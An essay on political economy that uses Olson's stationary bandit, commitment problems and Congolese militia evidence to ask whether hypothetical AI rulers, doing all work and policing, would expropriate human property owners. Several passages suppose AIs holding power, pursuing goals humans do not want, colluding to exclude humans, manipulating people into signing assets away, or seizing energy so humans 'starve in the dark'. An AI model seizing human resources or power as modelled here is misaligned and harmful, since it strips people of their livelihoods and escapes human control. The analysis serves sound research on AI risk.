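# Why powerful rulers respect property rights, and whether AI rulers would

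## Why a ruler who could take everything might not

Property is secure when owners can be confident of keeping what they own. Both thieves and governments threaten that security. An owner can call the police on a thief, but the government commands the police, appoints the judges and writes the law, so an owner it wants to dispossess may have nobody to turn to. In *The Politics of Property Rights*, a study of Mexico between 1876 and 1929, Haber, Razo and Maurer (2003) state that any government strong enough to arbitrate property rights is also strong enough to confiscate them.

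Strong governments often leave rich and nearly defenceless owners alone. Guive Assadi gives the example of Alaska in *The case for AI property rights*. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states have the votes to pass a constitutional amendment stripping Alaskans of every right, and they would easily win a civil war if Alaska resisted. They could divide the trillion among themselves, but they don't. The law doesn't explain their restraint, since they could change it, and neither does Alaskan firepower. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) ask the same question about states in general. The state is better at coercion than anyone else in the country, so "what prevents it from using violence to extract all the surplus?"

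This section is about what a ruler stands to gain or lose by taking property, not what the ruler morally owes. Some rulers have no doubt spared owners out of piety or affection, but an owner who depends on that has to hope the next ruler feels the same way.

### Property, possession and expropriation

A property right is a claim to use an asset, earn from it and transfer it, which the owner can expect others, including the ruler, to respect. A farmer with a full barn and an armed gang on the road possesses his grain, but he has a property right in it only if he has good reason to think that the gang, the neighbours and the king will all leave it alone. Olson (1993) makes the same distinction in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, where he argues that some people have possessions where bandits roam, but no society protects anyone's claim to them.

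A title deed is therefore only evidence of a property right. The right itself consists in what other people will do about the deed, so it can be secure or shaky while the deed stays the same. *on owning galaxies*, a LessWrong essay that attacks the idea of human fortunes surviving the arrival of superhuman AI, describes property rights as "entries in government databases" which people already ignore all the time. That is a fair description of the deed, but it leaves out how other people respond to it.

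Expropriation means taking an owner's asset, or nearly all its value, without compensation. The crudest way is to send soldiers to seize it. A ruler can also put a special tax on one kind of asset, high enough to leave the holder with almost nothing, or change the law so that the holder no longer owns the asset. North and Weingast describe how the English Crown, short of money in the early seventeenth century, redefined rights in its own favour. The amendment against the Alaskans would also be expropriation, even if the states passed it lawfully. An ordinary tax that leaves owners most of their income would not be, but some taxes fall between the ordinary and the ruinous, and no definition will clearly classify them all.

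People also lose fortunes without any expropriation, by selling too cheaply or lending to the wrong borrower. This distinction matters more for AI rulers than for human ones. According to the LessWrong essay, even an AI that nominally respected property rights could surely find a way to get people to sign everything over in a legally binding form. Signing at gunpoint is still expropriation, but someone who signs because the other side is much cleverer has made a bad bargain. They end up just as poor, though a different protection would have helped them. A ruler may have every incentive to respect property rights and still acquire most property by trade, so even a sound argument that expropriation is against a ruler's interest does not show that humans would stay rich.

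### A promise with nobody to enforce it

Suppose a ruler wants more mills because he can tax them, so he promises never to confiscate one. Once a merchant has built a mill, he cannot get his money back out of it, and the ruler can take the whole mill instead of a yearly tax. The merchant can foresee this, so he keeps his money in a form he can hide. Both are worse off than if the merchant had built the mill and the ruler had kept his promise.

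This is the commitment problem. A promise fails, even though both sides want it to hold, because the person making it will later have a reason to break it. A credible commitment is a promise that its maker will still have reason to keep. Two merchants can commit credibly by signing a contract, because a court will make either of them pay. But an autocrat, as Olson points out, can by definition overrule any judge in the country, and he concludes that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible. This power becomes a handicap when a ruler wants to borrow. Lenders know the law will punish a merchant who defaults, while a king must persuade them that he will repay when nobody can make him.

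Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, concludes that thriving markets need both a well-designed economic system and political institutions that credibly commit the state to honouring rights. But institutions consist of people, whom a ruler can ignore, bribe or shoot. With no outside enforcer, an arrangement lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party able to break it prefers to keep it, given what the others would do. North and Weingast apply this test to constitutions, whose major parties must have an incentive to keep the bargain after they have made it.

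A ruler's restraint can depend on what others would do in response. A general may leave a merchant's warehouse alone only because the other generals would turn on him if he looted it. If they would no longer do so, he would loot it, even with the same tastes and the same troops. People can also protect one another without formal powers. In a model by Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, in *Endogenous Property Rights*, people who have no power to block a redistribution still protect one another, because each foresees that the expropriation of others like him will end up hurting him. Oddly, giving more players a veto in this model can make property less safe.

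### How patient does the ruler have to be?

In the simplest case, a ruler's promise not to take everything enforces itself because breaking it would lose the ruler future revenue. Suppose a ruler who takes everything gets 100 this year and nothing afterward, because the owners have fled, hidden what they have left or stopped producing. A ruler who shows restraint gets 20 every year. If the ruler valued later revenue as much as immediate revenue, the total from restraint would equal the total from taking everything in the fifth year and exceed it from the sixth.

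Delay usually does cost something. Economists express the cost as a discount factor, a number d between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff one period from now is worth today. With a d of 0.9, a payment of 20 next year is worth 18 now, and the same payment in two years is worth 16.2. A higher d means a more patient ruler. The value today of restraint for ever is

20 + 20d + 20d² + 20d³ + … = 20/(1 − d).

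Restraint is worth at least as much as taking everything if 20/(1 − d) is at least 100, which requires d to be at least 0.8. When d is 0.9, restraint is worth 200, twice the value of taking everything. When d is 0.5, it is worth only 40, so the ruler takes everything.

A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to an interest rate of 25 per cent a year. Few people with a safe income discount the future so steeply, but a ruler's income is not always safe. A king collects future revenue only if he is still king when it arrives, so d must also reflect the chance of losing the throne. If a ruler would put d at 0.95 when certain to survive, but has a one-in-six chance each year of being overthrown, his effective d falls to about 0.79 and he gains more by taking. North and Weingast use this reasoning to explain why a ruler's reputation is not enough to protect lenders. Wars in early modern Europe kept getting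 more expensive and put regimes at risk, and sovereigns who might not survive repeatedly broke their agreements. Olson considers the extreme case of an autocrat who cares only about getting through the next year. Such a ruler gains by seizing any convenient asset that is worth more than the tax it will yield that year.

So far the example has taken it for granted that nothing is left after the taking, and this assumption does at least as much work as patience. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives a more general version. Let S be what the ruler gets in the year of taking, s what the ruler still gets in each later year, and T the yearly income from restraint. Then restraint pays if

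d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S at 100, T at 20 and s at 0, this gives the 0.8 already found. If the confiscated assets keep yielding income, the ruler needs a higher d to choose restraint, about 0.89 when s is 10 and 0.94 when s is 15. If s reaches 20, no amount of patience is enough, because the ruler collects 20 in every later year either way and gets 80 more in the first year by taking the assets.

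How far income falls after a mass confiscation is therefore an empirical question. Assadi's favourite example is War Communism, the Bolshevik programme of 1918 to 1921, which nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned the peasants' crops. In AXRP's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. But Russia was coming out of a world war and fighting a civil war, so confiscation cannot account for all of these losses. The Bolsheviks also still needed the work of the people they took from.

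Political economists have proposed four main reasons why a ruler might benefit from restraint. The ruler may profit from what the owners produce, which is the basis of Olson's theory of the "stationary bandit", who stays in one territory and taxes it instead of plundering it and moving on. Institutions may bind the ruler, as North and Weingast think they did in England after the revolution of 1688. The ruler may need to keep the peace among powerful people who would fight if they lost their privileges, an idea that John Wallis developed with North and Weingast and builds on in *Institutions, Organizations, and Interests* (2008). Or the ruler may fear the subjects. In *Liberalism*, Ludwig von Mises imagined a country of equally rich farmers who would all unite against any attack on property and bring the government down, though he thought a country with industry and big business was different.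 A ruler may have several of these reasons or none of them.

### Rulers that are not human

All four reasons come from thinking about human rulers, and mostly about owners who also work. Some recent writers have asked what would happen to human property if AI systems held power. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, described such a world for Assadi to confirm. In about 2100, AIs do basically all the work in the economy, and humans own some land and companies and live off the proceeds instead of working. Assadi calls these humans rentiers.

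The test case for the theories is a slightly fuller version of that world. AI agents do nearly all production, administration and policing, while humans own land, shares and bonds but can sell little labour. This case is hypothetical, and the theories don't depend on its being likely.

The test case is a hard one for the owners. In *The Emergence of Strong Property Rights*, Rajan and Zingales (2003) argue that property is relatively easy to defend when its owners can make the most of it, and much harder to defend when they collect rents just because they own it. Everyone in the test case who lives off inherited land or shares fits the second description. A field that machines plough may yield the same crop whoever holds the title, which would push s in the inequality above up towards T. Assadi contrasts his scenario with a proposal by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon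 Goldstein, in which AIs still want to hire humans, for instance to maintain data centres. The test case removes nearly all of that demand.

Much also depends on how many AIs there are. In one of the test case's three variants, a single AI holds all the power. Assadi, who is mostly optimistic that humans would keep their property, concedes that this AI would have no instrumental reason not to steal everything, because it could do everything by itself and would have no economy to preserve and no other agents to alarm. In another variant, several AIs have different goals and none can rule alone. Each then has to consider what the others would conclude from an attack on human owners, and whether it might be the next target. The LessWrong essay counters that the AIs might respect one another's property and leave humans out of the agreement.

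In the remaining variant, new generations of AI arrive over time and the older ones become obsolete. Assadi labels the generations A, B and C, from weakest to strongest. The A systems work, save and acquire property until nobody needs their work any more. They are then in the same position as the humans, who own property but have nothing else to offer. If the A systems have helped establish that the useless may be stripped of their property, they can now be stripped of theirs.

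The AIs in any of these variants may or may not care about humans. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect that AI systems of human-level ability would by default pursue goals that humans do not want. Assadi finds that most current frontier models have values closer to his own than the average person does. As the LessWrong essay points out, even an AI that had humanity's interests at heart would have no obvious reason to preserve the existing distribution of wealth when it took over, and might redistribute it all.

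The theories are about whether human property is safe from an AI that doesn't care about humans. Thompson's model assumes such an AI by giving human welfare zero weight in its decisions. His example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which needs zinc that humans own. It will take the zinc unless leaving it with its owners would get it more paperclips in the long run.

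## Olson's stationary bandit

Olson assumed a ruler as indifferent to his subjects as the paperclip-making AI is to the owners of the zinc, and concluded that even this ruler would often protect them. He got the idea while reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily, but he had a reputation for suppressing bandits and defeated the sizeable army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. This was puzzling, because Feng robbed them continuously, while the bandits robbed them and left.

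### Why a bandit would settle down

When several gangs roam the same country, any grain that one gang leaves a farmer goes to the next gang, so each takes everything it can carry. Farmers who expect this have little reason to grow more than they can eat or hide. Soon little is left to steal, so the bandits are poor too.

A gang leader can get richer than he would by plunder if he seizes a territory, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share of what people there produce. Because people keep the rest, they have reason to plant more, save and invest, and part of a large harvest is worth more to him than all of a tiny one. He will also want to forbid murder, because it leaves him fewer people to tax, and to build a road if it adds more to his receipts than it costs. Olson compares this stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and contrasts him with a wolf that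 preys on elk. He doesn't dwell on the fact that a rancher also slaughters a cow once it is worth more dead, and that a bandit's self-interest likewise protects his subjects only while they are worth more to him alive.

Olson thought that most governments of large populations began this way rather than by agreement. A band of 50 or 100 people can keep the peace voluntarily, because each family gets a noticeable part of the benefit. In a society of a million, someone who works for public order gets only about a millionth of the benefit of his own work, so hardly anyone bothers. A bandit who collects the taxes gets enough of the benefit to make the effort worthwhile. But he needs subjects who produce more than they consume. Olson pointed out that hunter-gatherers had little reason to conquer each other or keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own subsistence to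 justify guarding him.

### The encompassing interest

When a country's income falls, a ruler who collects a third of it bears a third of the loss. Olson calls such a large stake in a society's total income an encompassing interest. A thief who steals a farmer's plough has no such stake, and loses practically nothing when the harvest fails.

The size of the ruler's stake determines when he should stop taking. Suppose he gets a third of national income, and taking one more dollar from his subjects discourages so much work that national income falls by three dollars. He gains the dollar and loses a third of three dollars, so he breaks even, and taking any more would cost him money. Olson's rule is that a ruling interest should stop redistributing to itself when the last dollar it takes reduces national income by the reciprocal of its share. The same rule applies to public goods, such as roads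 or policing. A ruler with a one-third share will spend on them until his last dollar adds only three dollars to national income, even though his subjects would benefit from further spending.

A ruler with a small stake in the country's income is much more destructive. Olson estimates that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 per cent of the country's earning capacity. If it could redistribute income as it liked, it would have no reason to stop until each dollar it gained cost the country at least a hundred.

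A larger stake has the opposite effect. If a governing majority also earns a third of national income in the market, it cares about those earnings as well as its tax receipts. At the autocrat's preferred tax rate, the majority's last dollar of tax would cost it two dollars, one in lost revenue and one in lost earnings, so it chooses a lower rate.

McGuire and Olson (1996) formally prove these results in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. In their model, the ruler chooses a single tax rate and how much to spend on public goods. More public goods raise what the economy could produce, while a higher tax rate reduces what people actually produce. The autocrat keeps the revenue left after paying for public goods.

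It is easiest to see how this works with spending on public goods held fixed. Suppose the country would produce 100 if there were no tax, and produces 100(1 − t) at a tax rate of t. An autocrat with no other income wants the highest revenue, which is

100t(1 − t).

This peaks when t is 1/2. A ruling group that earns a third of market income wants the highest total of revenue and its own earnings after tax, or

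100t(1 − t) + (1/3) × 100(1 − t)².

This peaks when t is 1/4. The group gains by halving the autocrat's rate, even though it collects less tax:

| | At a rate of 1/2 | At a rate of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 50 | 75 |
| Tax revenue | 25 | 18.75 |
| Ruling group's earnings after tax | 8.33 | 18.75 |
| Ruling group's total income | 33.33 | 37.50 |
| Income left to everyone else | 16.67 | 37.50 |

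The reciprocal rule holds here too. At a tax rate of 1/4, the group receives half of all income, so it should stop raising the rate when taking another dollar from everyone else costs the country two dollars. Everyone else earns $50 before tax, so taking another dollar from them means raising the rate by two percentage points, which does reduce output by two dollars.

If the group earns a fraction F of market income, its best rate in this example is (1 − 2F)/(2 − 2F). The rate falls to zero when F reaches one half, and from there on the group taxes only to pay for public goods. McGuire and Olson call a stake this large a "super-encompassing" interest, and they prove that a majority with such a stake takes nothing for itself and provides the ideal level of public goods.

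So a ruler who owns a large share of the economy will tax everyone else less. But this result depends heavily on everyone paying the same rate. With a single rate, the ruling group cannot tax outsiders more without also discouraging its own members from producing, and it cannot single out people who would keep producing income however heavily it taxed them.

Suppose that 80 of the 100 comes from work, which responds to tax as before, and 20 is rent from land, which yields the same whatever the tax. An autocrat limited to a single rate would set it at 62.5 per cent and collect 31.25. Landowners would keep 7.5 of their 20, but only because a higher rate would discourage so much work that total revenue would fall. If he could tax land separately, he would tax work at 50 per cent and take all of the rent, for a total of 40. The workers would be better off, while the landowners would still own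 the land but keep none of the income from it.

### What happens to assets that already exist

A ruler can also take the asset itself. Suppose a mill yields 10 a year and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The mill is worth 100, because 100 in the bank would earn the same income. A ruler who takes a third of the yield in tax gets 3.33 a year, which has a present value of about 33. If he seizes the mill and it runs just as well under his own manager, he gets the whole 100.

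As in Thompson's model, patience does not protect an asset that yields just as much after the ruler takes it. The mill has some protection if it would run badly in his hands, but he still gains by taking it as long as it yields more than a third of what it did before.

The ruler has a reason to spare the mill if taking it would stop other people from building mills. Olson argues that subjects who fear expropriation invest less, which lowers tax collections in the long run. In the example, the ruler forgoes 67 by leaving the mill alone, while each new mill worth 100 would bring him 33 in taxes at no cost to himself. Seizing the old mill is therefore a mistake only if it would prevent the equivalent, in present value, of at least two new ones.

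If a ruler seizes one mill, other investors will wonder about their own, so a single seizure could frighten a whole country of investors. But this protects owners only to the extent that the ruler needs further investment. The protection is strong for a manufacturer who reinvests his profits, or for a farmer who knows his own soil better than any official. It is much weaker for an absentee landlord, because his land was there before him, his tenants do the farming, and he may never invest more. If the ruler could convince everyone that he would take only old estates, investors would have little reason to stop building mills.

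But a ruler who has just broken one set of promises will have trouble convincing them that he means to keep the rest, and this helps the landlord. Anyone who lives off existing property, like the humans in the test case, has to hope that investors whom the ruler still needs would see taking that property as a threat to themselves.

### How long the ruler expects to last

The more likely a ruler is to be overthrown, the less he cares about future investment and the closer his incentives come to those of a roving bandit. At the limit, Olson writes, "that is what he becomes." A king also has a roving bandit's reasons to strip a province he might lose. When war makes borders uncertain, he may be confident that he will still rule somewhere next year but have no idea whether he will hold that province.

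Olson sees evidence for this in the old wish "long live the king." Subjects had a selfish reason to mean it, because a king who expected many more years on the throne had more to lose by plundering them. Hereditary succession may have helped for the same reason. A king's eldest son is almost never the ablest person in the country, but a king who cares about his son's inheritance will plan beyond his own death.

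Most autocrats have no such reliable way to pass on power, and this is hard for them to fix. A council strong enough to install a dictator's successor against all opposition would also be strong enough to remove the dictator. An absolute ruler can't allow that, so the succession stays unsettled until he dies or loses power, and nobody can be sure how the next ruler will treat property.

This adds to the commitment problem, because an autocrat's interest in keeping his word can change overnight if he falls ill, quarrels with his generals or loses his heir. Even a sincere and secure ruler will therefore see less investment than he would like. Olson admitted that his model is somewhat too optimistic about autocracies, because it assumes that the ruler has an indefinitely long horizon and that his subjects believe it. He knew of no long unbroken line of absolute rulers who had always respected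 property and contracts. He thought that only secure democracies gave people confidence in their rights across generations, because the courts and laws that restrain a democratic leader outlast him. North and Weingast examined this kind of protection in detail.

### Bandits in eastern Congo

In the 1990s the government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo lost direct control of large parts of the country's east. Armed groups moved in, some of which closely resembled small states. One militia, the NDC-R, which had 2,028 Kalashnikovs, collected a monthly poll tax in 108 villages and held censuses to support it. It also charged businesses a 10 per cent turnover tax, taking the state's own rate into account when setting it.

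In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) used sudden changes in mineral prices to find out when such groups settle. He and a team of ten surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites, year by year from 1995. They spent a week in each village and checked the memories of local experts against private interviews with households. The first price shock came in 2000, when Sony announced the PlayStation 2, which needed coltan. The price of coltan rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram, then collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe investment.

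Coltan is harder than gold to hide from a tax collector. Porters carry coltan out of the mine in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, which armed men at a roadblock can easily spot. A day's gold weighs only a few grams, so miners can hide or even swallow it. A stationary bandit should therefore settle at the coltan mines when coltan becomes valuable, but has less reason to settle at the gold mines when gold does.

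That is roughly what happened. In the 2018 manuscript of the study, Sánchez de la Sierra combines taxation, security services and control of the site into one index. When the American coltan price doubled, this index rose at coltan mines by 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much observations typically vary). The effect was concentrated near airstrips, where traders could fly the ore out. When the gold price rose, armed groups instead settled in the villages where miners spent their money. The corresponding index there rose by 0.33 standard deviations for a doubling of the price, and the groups sold work permits and taxed food markets. In 2000 the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, as groups fought to become the stationary bandit.

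Whether the villagers gained depended on who settled among them. Sánchez de la Sierra measured their welfare by cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people moving in. His index was 0.24 standard deviations higher when a militia from the region controlled the village, and 0.32 higher under units of the Congolese army, which ran their own protection rackets. Under groups with outside ties, such as Rwandan rebels, it was no higher than without a stationary bandit. He found a similar contrast between militias and outsiders in villages that armed groups left after a 2003 peace agreement. These results qualify Olson's story. A selfish bandit may protect producers and then take all the extra income his protection makes possible. Sánchez de la Sierra argues that the militias and the army gave some weight to the villagers' welfare, while the outsiders did not. Consistent with this, a test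 of villagers' unconscious associations showed a bias in favour of well-known popular militias and the army and against the outsiders.

The price shocks are a poor test of the time horizon's effect, because a richer mine attracts rivals as well as settlers, so the group that holds it may expect a shorter stay. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) uses a better test, a military operation called Kimia II. Before 2009 the FDLR, a Rwandan rebel group, ruled much of the remote Basile district. It levied poll taxes in 94 per cent of its villages and took about $65 a year from each household. Armed attacks of any kind were about half as common there as elsewhere. In the operation, some 22,000 Congolese soldiers and 8,000 UN troops drove out at most 4,000 rebels, who gave up their villages without a fight and withdrew into the nearby forest.

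The rebels could no longer tax the villages but could still reach them. The yearly chance that the FDLR would attack a village it had formerly controlled rose from 7 to 24 per cent, and the increase lasted four to five years. Kidnapping and rape rose too. Henn and colleagues find that the rebels mostly came to steal, rather than to take revenge or win back their territory. They avoided villages where soldiers were staying and used informants to find out who had anything worth taking. One villager explained that groups without lasting control pillage because "there is nothing for them to save."

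This is good evidence for the time-horizon condition, since the same men robbed people they had previously protected. It relies on memory, though, and only 18 of the surveyed villages were in Basile. The rebels had also lost their income, so they may have been stealing out of need. But need alone doesn't explain why, even before the operation, when they had tax revenue, they protected the villages they taxed and pillaged villages they did not control.

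### Do long-serving rulers respect property?

The Congolese groups were small and their subjects were mostly poor. Olson and three co-authors tested the same idea on national governments in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer et al., 1996). Nobody can observe how long a dictator expects to last, so they used the number of years he had already ruled as a proxy.

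This is a reasonable substitute, because a dictator's power depends on what his officers expect of one another. Each officer obeys if he thinks the others will, and the longer they have all obeyed, the safer it is to assume they will continue. Coup attempts between 1948 and 1982 followed this pattern. The probability of an attempt was 32 per cent in an autocrat's first year, 20 per cent in his second, and below 10 per cent in most years after the sixth.

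Clague and colleagues compared tenure with six measures of how secure property and contracts were. Two were risk ratings that firms sold to foreign investors, and a third was bankers' opinion of how likely a government was to default. They also used inflation and the black-market premium on foreign currency. The sixth measure, "contract-intensive money", is the share of the money supply that people keep in banks rather than in cash. People who fear that the government or the bank will take their deposits hold more cash, so a high share suggests that they trust contracts. After allowing for income per head and changes over time, longer tenure was associated with better protection on all six measures, and the association was statistically significant for three.

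The results for democracies also fit the theory. Older democracies did better than young ones. In countries that switched between democracy and autocracy, the autocratic periods had lower inflation, more contract-intensive money and better scores from one of the rating firms. A new democracy may also be short-lived, and its leaders may be tempted to confiscate from unpopular minorities to win the next election.

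Respecting property may help rulers last longer, in which case long tenure would be the effect and not the cause. Clague and colleagues argue that the bias probably runs the other way, since a threatened dictator can seize assets to pay his soldiers and stay in power. Polishchuk's *Ruling Elites' Rotation and Asset Ownership* (2015) describes the evidence on tenure and property rights as mixed. It cites Besley and Ghatak (2010), who found that countries with less government turnover tended to have less secure property rights, and Holcombe and Boudreaux (2013), whose work suggested that an autocrat's longer tenure could go with better institutions.

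Even if the 1996 results are right, they are little evidence of how rulers treat idle owners. A patient stationary bandit has the most reason to reassure foreign investors, bankers and depositors, because he hopes to attract their money again next year. A government could score well on most of the six measures while breaking up the estates of its old landed families.

### Stalin and Mao

Stalin ruled the Soviet Union for about a quarter of a century and Mao ruled China for 27 years. Both closely fit Olson's description of a stationary bandit, since they stayed in one country and had a claim on a large part of everything their subjects produced. Yet Stalin forced the peasants into collective farms, and millions died in the famine that followed. Mao's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions.

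Olson has part of an answer. He claimed that a stationary bandit would want his subjects to produce, not that the bandit would make them prosperous. The ruler can use what they produce for his own ends, and Olson thought most of the burden autocrats impose comes from their pursuit of military power, prestige and territory, rather than from their palaces. Stalin did well in those terms, since he turned the Soviet Union into a superpower.

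In a footnote, Olson attributes this success to an innovation he calls "implicit tax-price discrimination", which allowed Stalinist regimes to take a larger share of output for their own purposes than any other regimes had. The name comes from the theory of monopoly, in which a monopolist who can charge different prices charges the most to customers who would buy anyway. A ruler can likewise take nearly everything that people would produce in any case, and leave them more of the extra output that they would produce only for a reward. If he owns the factories and sets the wages, he can do this by keeping basic pay very low and paying bonuses for additional work. But the system came to depend on its managers, and Olson argues that this eventually destroyed it, long after Stalin's death.

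This keeps the claim that rulers follow their interests but gives up the single tax rate, which provided much of the protection owners had in the model. A ruler with Stalin's methods gets more out of his subjects by owning the land and factories himself. He still has an encompassing interest in what the country produces and still needs its workers, but private owners are now an obstacle to him.

Mao is harder to explain, because the famine destroyed output that his own power depended on. Olson could reply that rulers act on what they believe is in their interest, and that Mao believed the communes would produce more than private farms. Olson does call the assumption of rational self-interest a caricature. The study by Clague and colleagues doesn't help here, because its sample leaves out most communist countries. But if Olson's reply is correct, an owner's safety depends on the ruler's opinion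 of his own abilities, because a ruler who thinks he can run a farm as well as the farmer has the same reason to take it whether or not he is right.

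## Would AI rulers need what humans produce?

Olson's bandit spares his subjects because he lives on what they produce. In the test case, AI agents produce nearly everything, so an AI ruler might not have this reason to spare people. Thompson is more hopeful. He applies Olson's reasoning to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans, and concludes that it would probably leave people enough to keep them producing, even if it cared nothing for them.

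### The owners of the zinc

Thompson starts with a fairly weak version of his paperclip-making AI. It can buy zinc from human owners or steal it, and humans can punish theft by fining the AI, cutting off its internet access or capping its electricity. Punishing the AI also hurts the humans, so they will do it only if the theft would hurt them more. Otherwise, the AI can foresee that they won't punish it, and it steals. The threat of punishment by humans doesn't help the owners in the test case, where the police are AIs too.

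Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each with its own area. People can now move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. An AI that steals everything drives people away and loses much of its future zinc, so a patient AI takes a smaller share to keep them there. This only works if people can take their productive capacity with them. Miners can take their skills, but landlords can't take their land and shareholders can't take their factories. The arrangement could also fail if the rival AIs collude, as Thompson acknowledges.

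Next he removes the rivals. The AI can now take what it likes from people who have nowhere to go, as Olson's bandit can, and it will tax them rather than steal everything if

d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

As before, S is its income in the year it steals everything, s its income in each later year, T the yearly tax and d the discount factor. Rearranging the inequality makes the trade-off easier to see:

S − T ≤ (T − s) × d/(1 − d).

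The left side is the immediate gain from stealing, and the right side is the present value of losing T − s in every later year. If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the AI gains 70 once and then loses 20 a year, so it prefers to tax if d is at least 0.78.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition easily. It can back itself up and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. But it can still lose power to a newer model. If newer models arrive every year or two, it may expect to rule for less time than a middle-aged king.

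His last case is an AI that gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same zinc, so it has no future taxes to protect. The solution comes from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough zinc for themselves, which leaves little worth stealing, and an AI that wants more has to pay in advance. Let E be the value of the zinc to the AI after paying for it, and let I be what the AI would get by ignoring people and working on something else. The zinc arrives later, so the AI makes the deal only if d × E is at least I. With E at 50 and I at 40, d must be at least 0.8. People then deliver, because otherwise the AI would take what little they had.

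Humans can refuse to mine zinc, but they can't withhold the ore in the ground from an AI that is able to dig. The humans in the test case mostly own things that already exist, so the closest they can come to going on strike is threatening to destroy their property. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein imagine a "dead hand" system that would wreck resources AIs value if AIs seized power. Humans would have to build it before the AIs controlled the police.

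Thompson concludes that a ruler would confiscate everything only if punishment, escape and patience all failed to restrain it. Even if he is right, his argument gives a ruler more reason to protect production than ownership, so people could be quite safe from such a ruler and own nothing. He notes that an AI might enslave people, but argues that it would still give them food, healthcare and education if that raised their output over time.

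### When machines can replace the owners

Thompson assumes throughout that T is greater than s, meaning that the AI would get more each year from tax than it would after stealing. His reasons are that people who have lost everything have little incentive to produce, and that the theft may permanently damage their ability to produce. Both reasons are about output that depends on human effort. If machines can work the seized assets, the AI's income need not fall much, and it could rise.

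Suppose that machines use the assets better, so that s is 40 instead of 10. The AI would then need a discount factor of at least 70/60, or about 1.17, to prefer taxing, which is impossible because no discount factor can exceed 1. Seizing the assets gains the AI 70 more than taxing in the first year and 10 more in every later year, so even a patient AI has no reason to tax. This case extends Thompson's model, since his assumption rules it out. The table shows how quickly the required patience rises as machines get better at replacing the owners, with S still at 100 and T at 30.

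| Yearly income after stealing (s) | Lowest d at which the AI prefers to tax |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | None |

Extreme patience gives owners little extra protection. An AI with a d of 0.95 won't steal as long as s is at most about 26, and raising d to 0.999 raises that limit only to just under 30. So even if digital minds are as patient as Thompson expects, owners are safe only while the AI would get less by running their assets than by taxing the people who run them. We can call this the replacement condition.

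An AI that seizes assets can run them worse than their owners did and still gain, as Olson's bandit could with the mill, provided it earns more from them than it would have collected in tax. The lower the tax, the easier this is. An AI that collects only 5 a year from the owners gains by replacing them if it can earn more than 5 a year from the assets itself.

Owners may also expect to be replaced. An AI with an s of 10 today might expect better robots to raise s to 40 within ten years. The AI would then tax the owners now and seize their mines later. Owners who foresaw this would stop maintaining their mines as the seizure approached, which would reduce tax revenue and give the AI a reason to seize the mines sooner.

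Thompson argues that a self-sufficient AI, one that doesn't need human inputs, would have little reason to steal. It might cause pollution or other harm, but he argues that people could pay it to stop the harm. However, an AI that doesn't need human workers could still want the land they live on. Paying it also works only if people have something to offer that it can't just take.

### Comparative advantage

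Even if machines can do a job, an AI may not want to use them for it. In a footnote, Thompson argues that even an AI that is better than people at making zinc has more valuable things to do, such as designing nanomachines. Any computing power it uses on zinc is unavailable for that work. People give up much less by making zinc, so the AI may prefer to leave it to them. In the inequality, s stays low because running the assets would take the AI away from more valuable work.

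Economists call this comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein illustrate it with Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

This works because Alice is short of time and Betty doesn't use up any of it. AIs can copy themselves, so they are more likely to run short of chips or energy, and Salib and Goldstein show that the outcome depends on which. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips might hire them to maintain its servers and pay them with something it can produce easily, such as a vaccine formula. But people do need energy. Suppose a robot uses 2 kilowatt-hours to maintain a rack of servers, while feeding and housing a human who does the same work takes 20. An AI that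 is short of energy saves 18 kilowatt-hours by using the robot. Its incentive, they write, would be to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark."

Land can also have competing uses. Comparative advantage explains who should do which job given what each side already owns, but it doesn't show that either side should let the other keep what it owns. Wanting to hire Betty gives Alice no reason to let Betty keep her house. Suppose a family's work is worth 5 a year to an AI, and the family lives on a field that would yield 50 a year if the AI covered it with solar panels. The AI would gain more by evicting the family than by trading with it, and if it could rehouse the family cheaply in a tower block, it could get nearly all 55.

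Even if human work is worth something to an AI, human property is safe only if the AI can't get that work without letting people keep their property, or if the property is worth more to the AI in their hands than in its own. The second condition might protect a farmer who knows his own soil for a while, but it wouldn't protect someone who owns a field and has never farmed it.

### What human work would be worth

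Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages in an economy with artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of computing power. The amount of any task that gets done is

L + Q/α,

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power assigned to the task, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. If α is 5, ten units of computing do as much as two units of labour.

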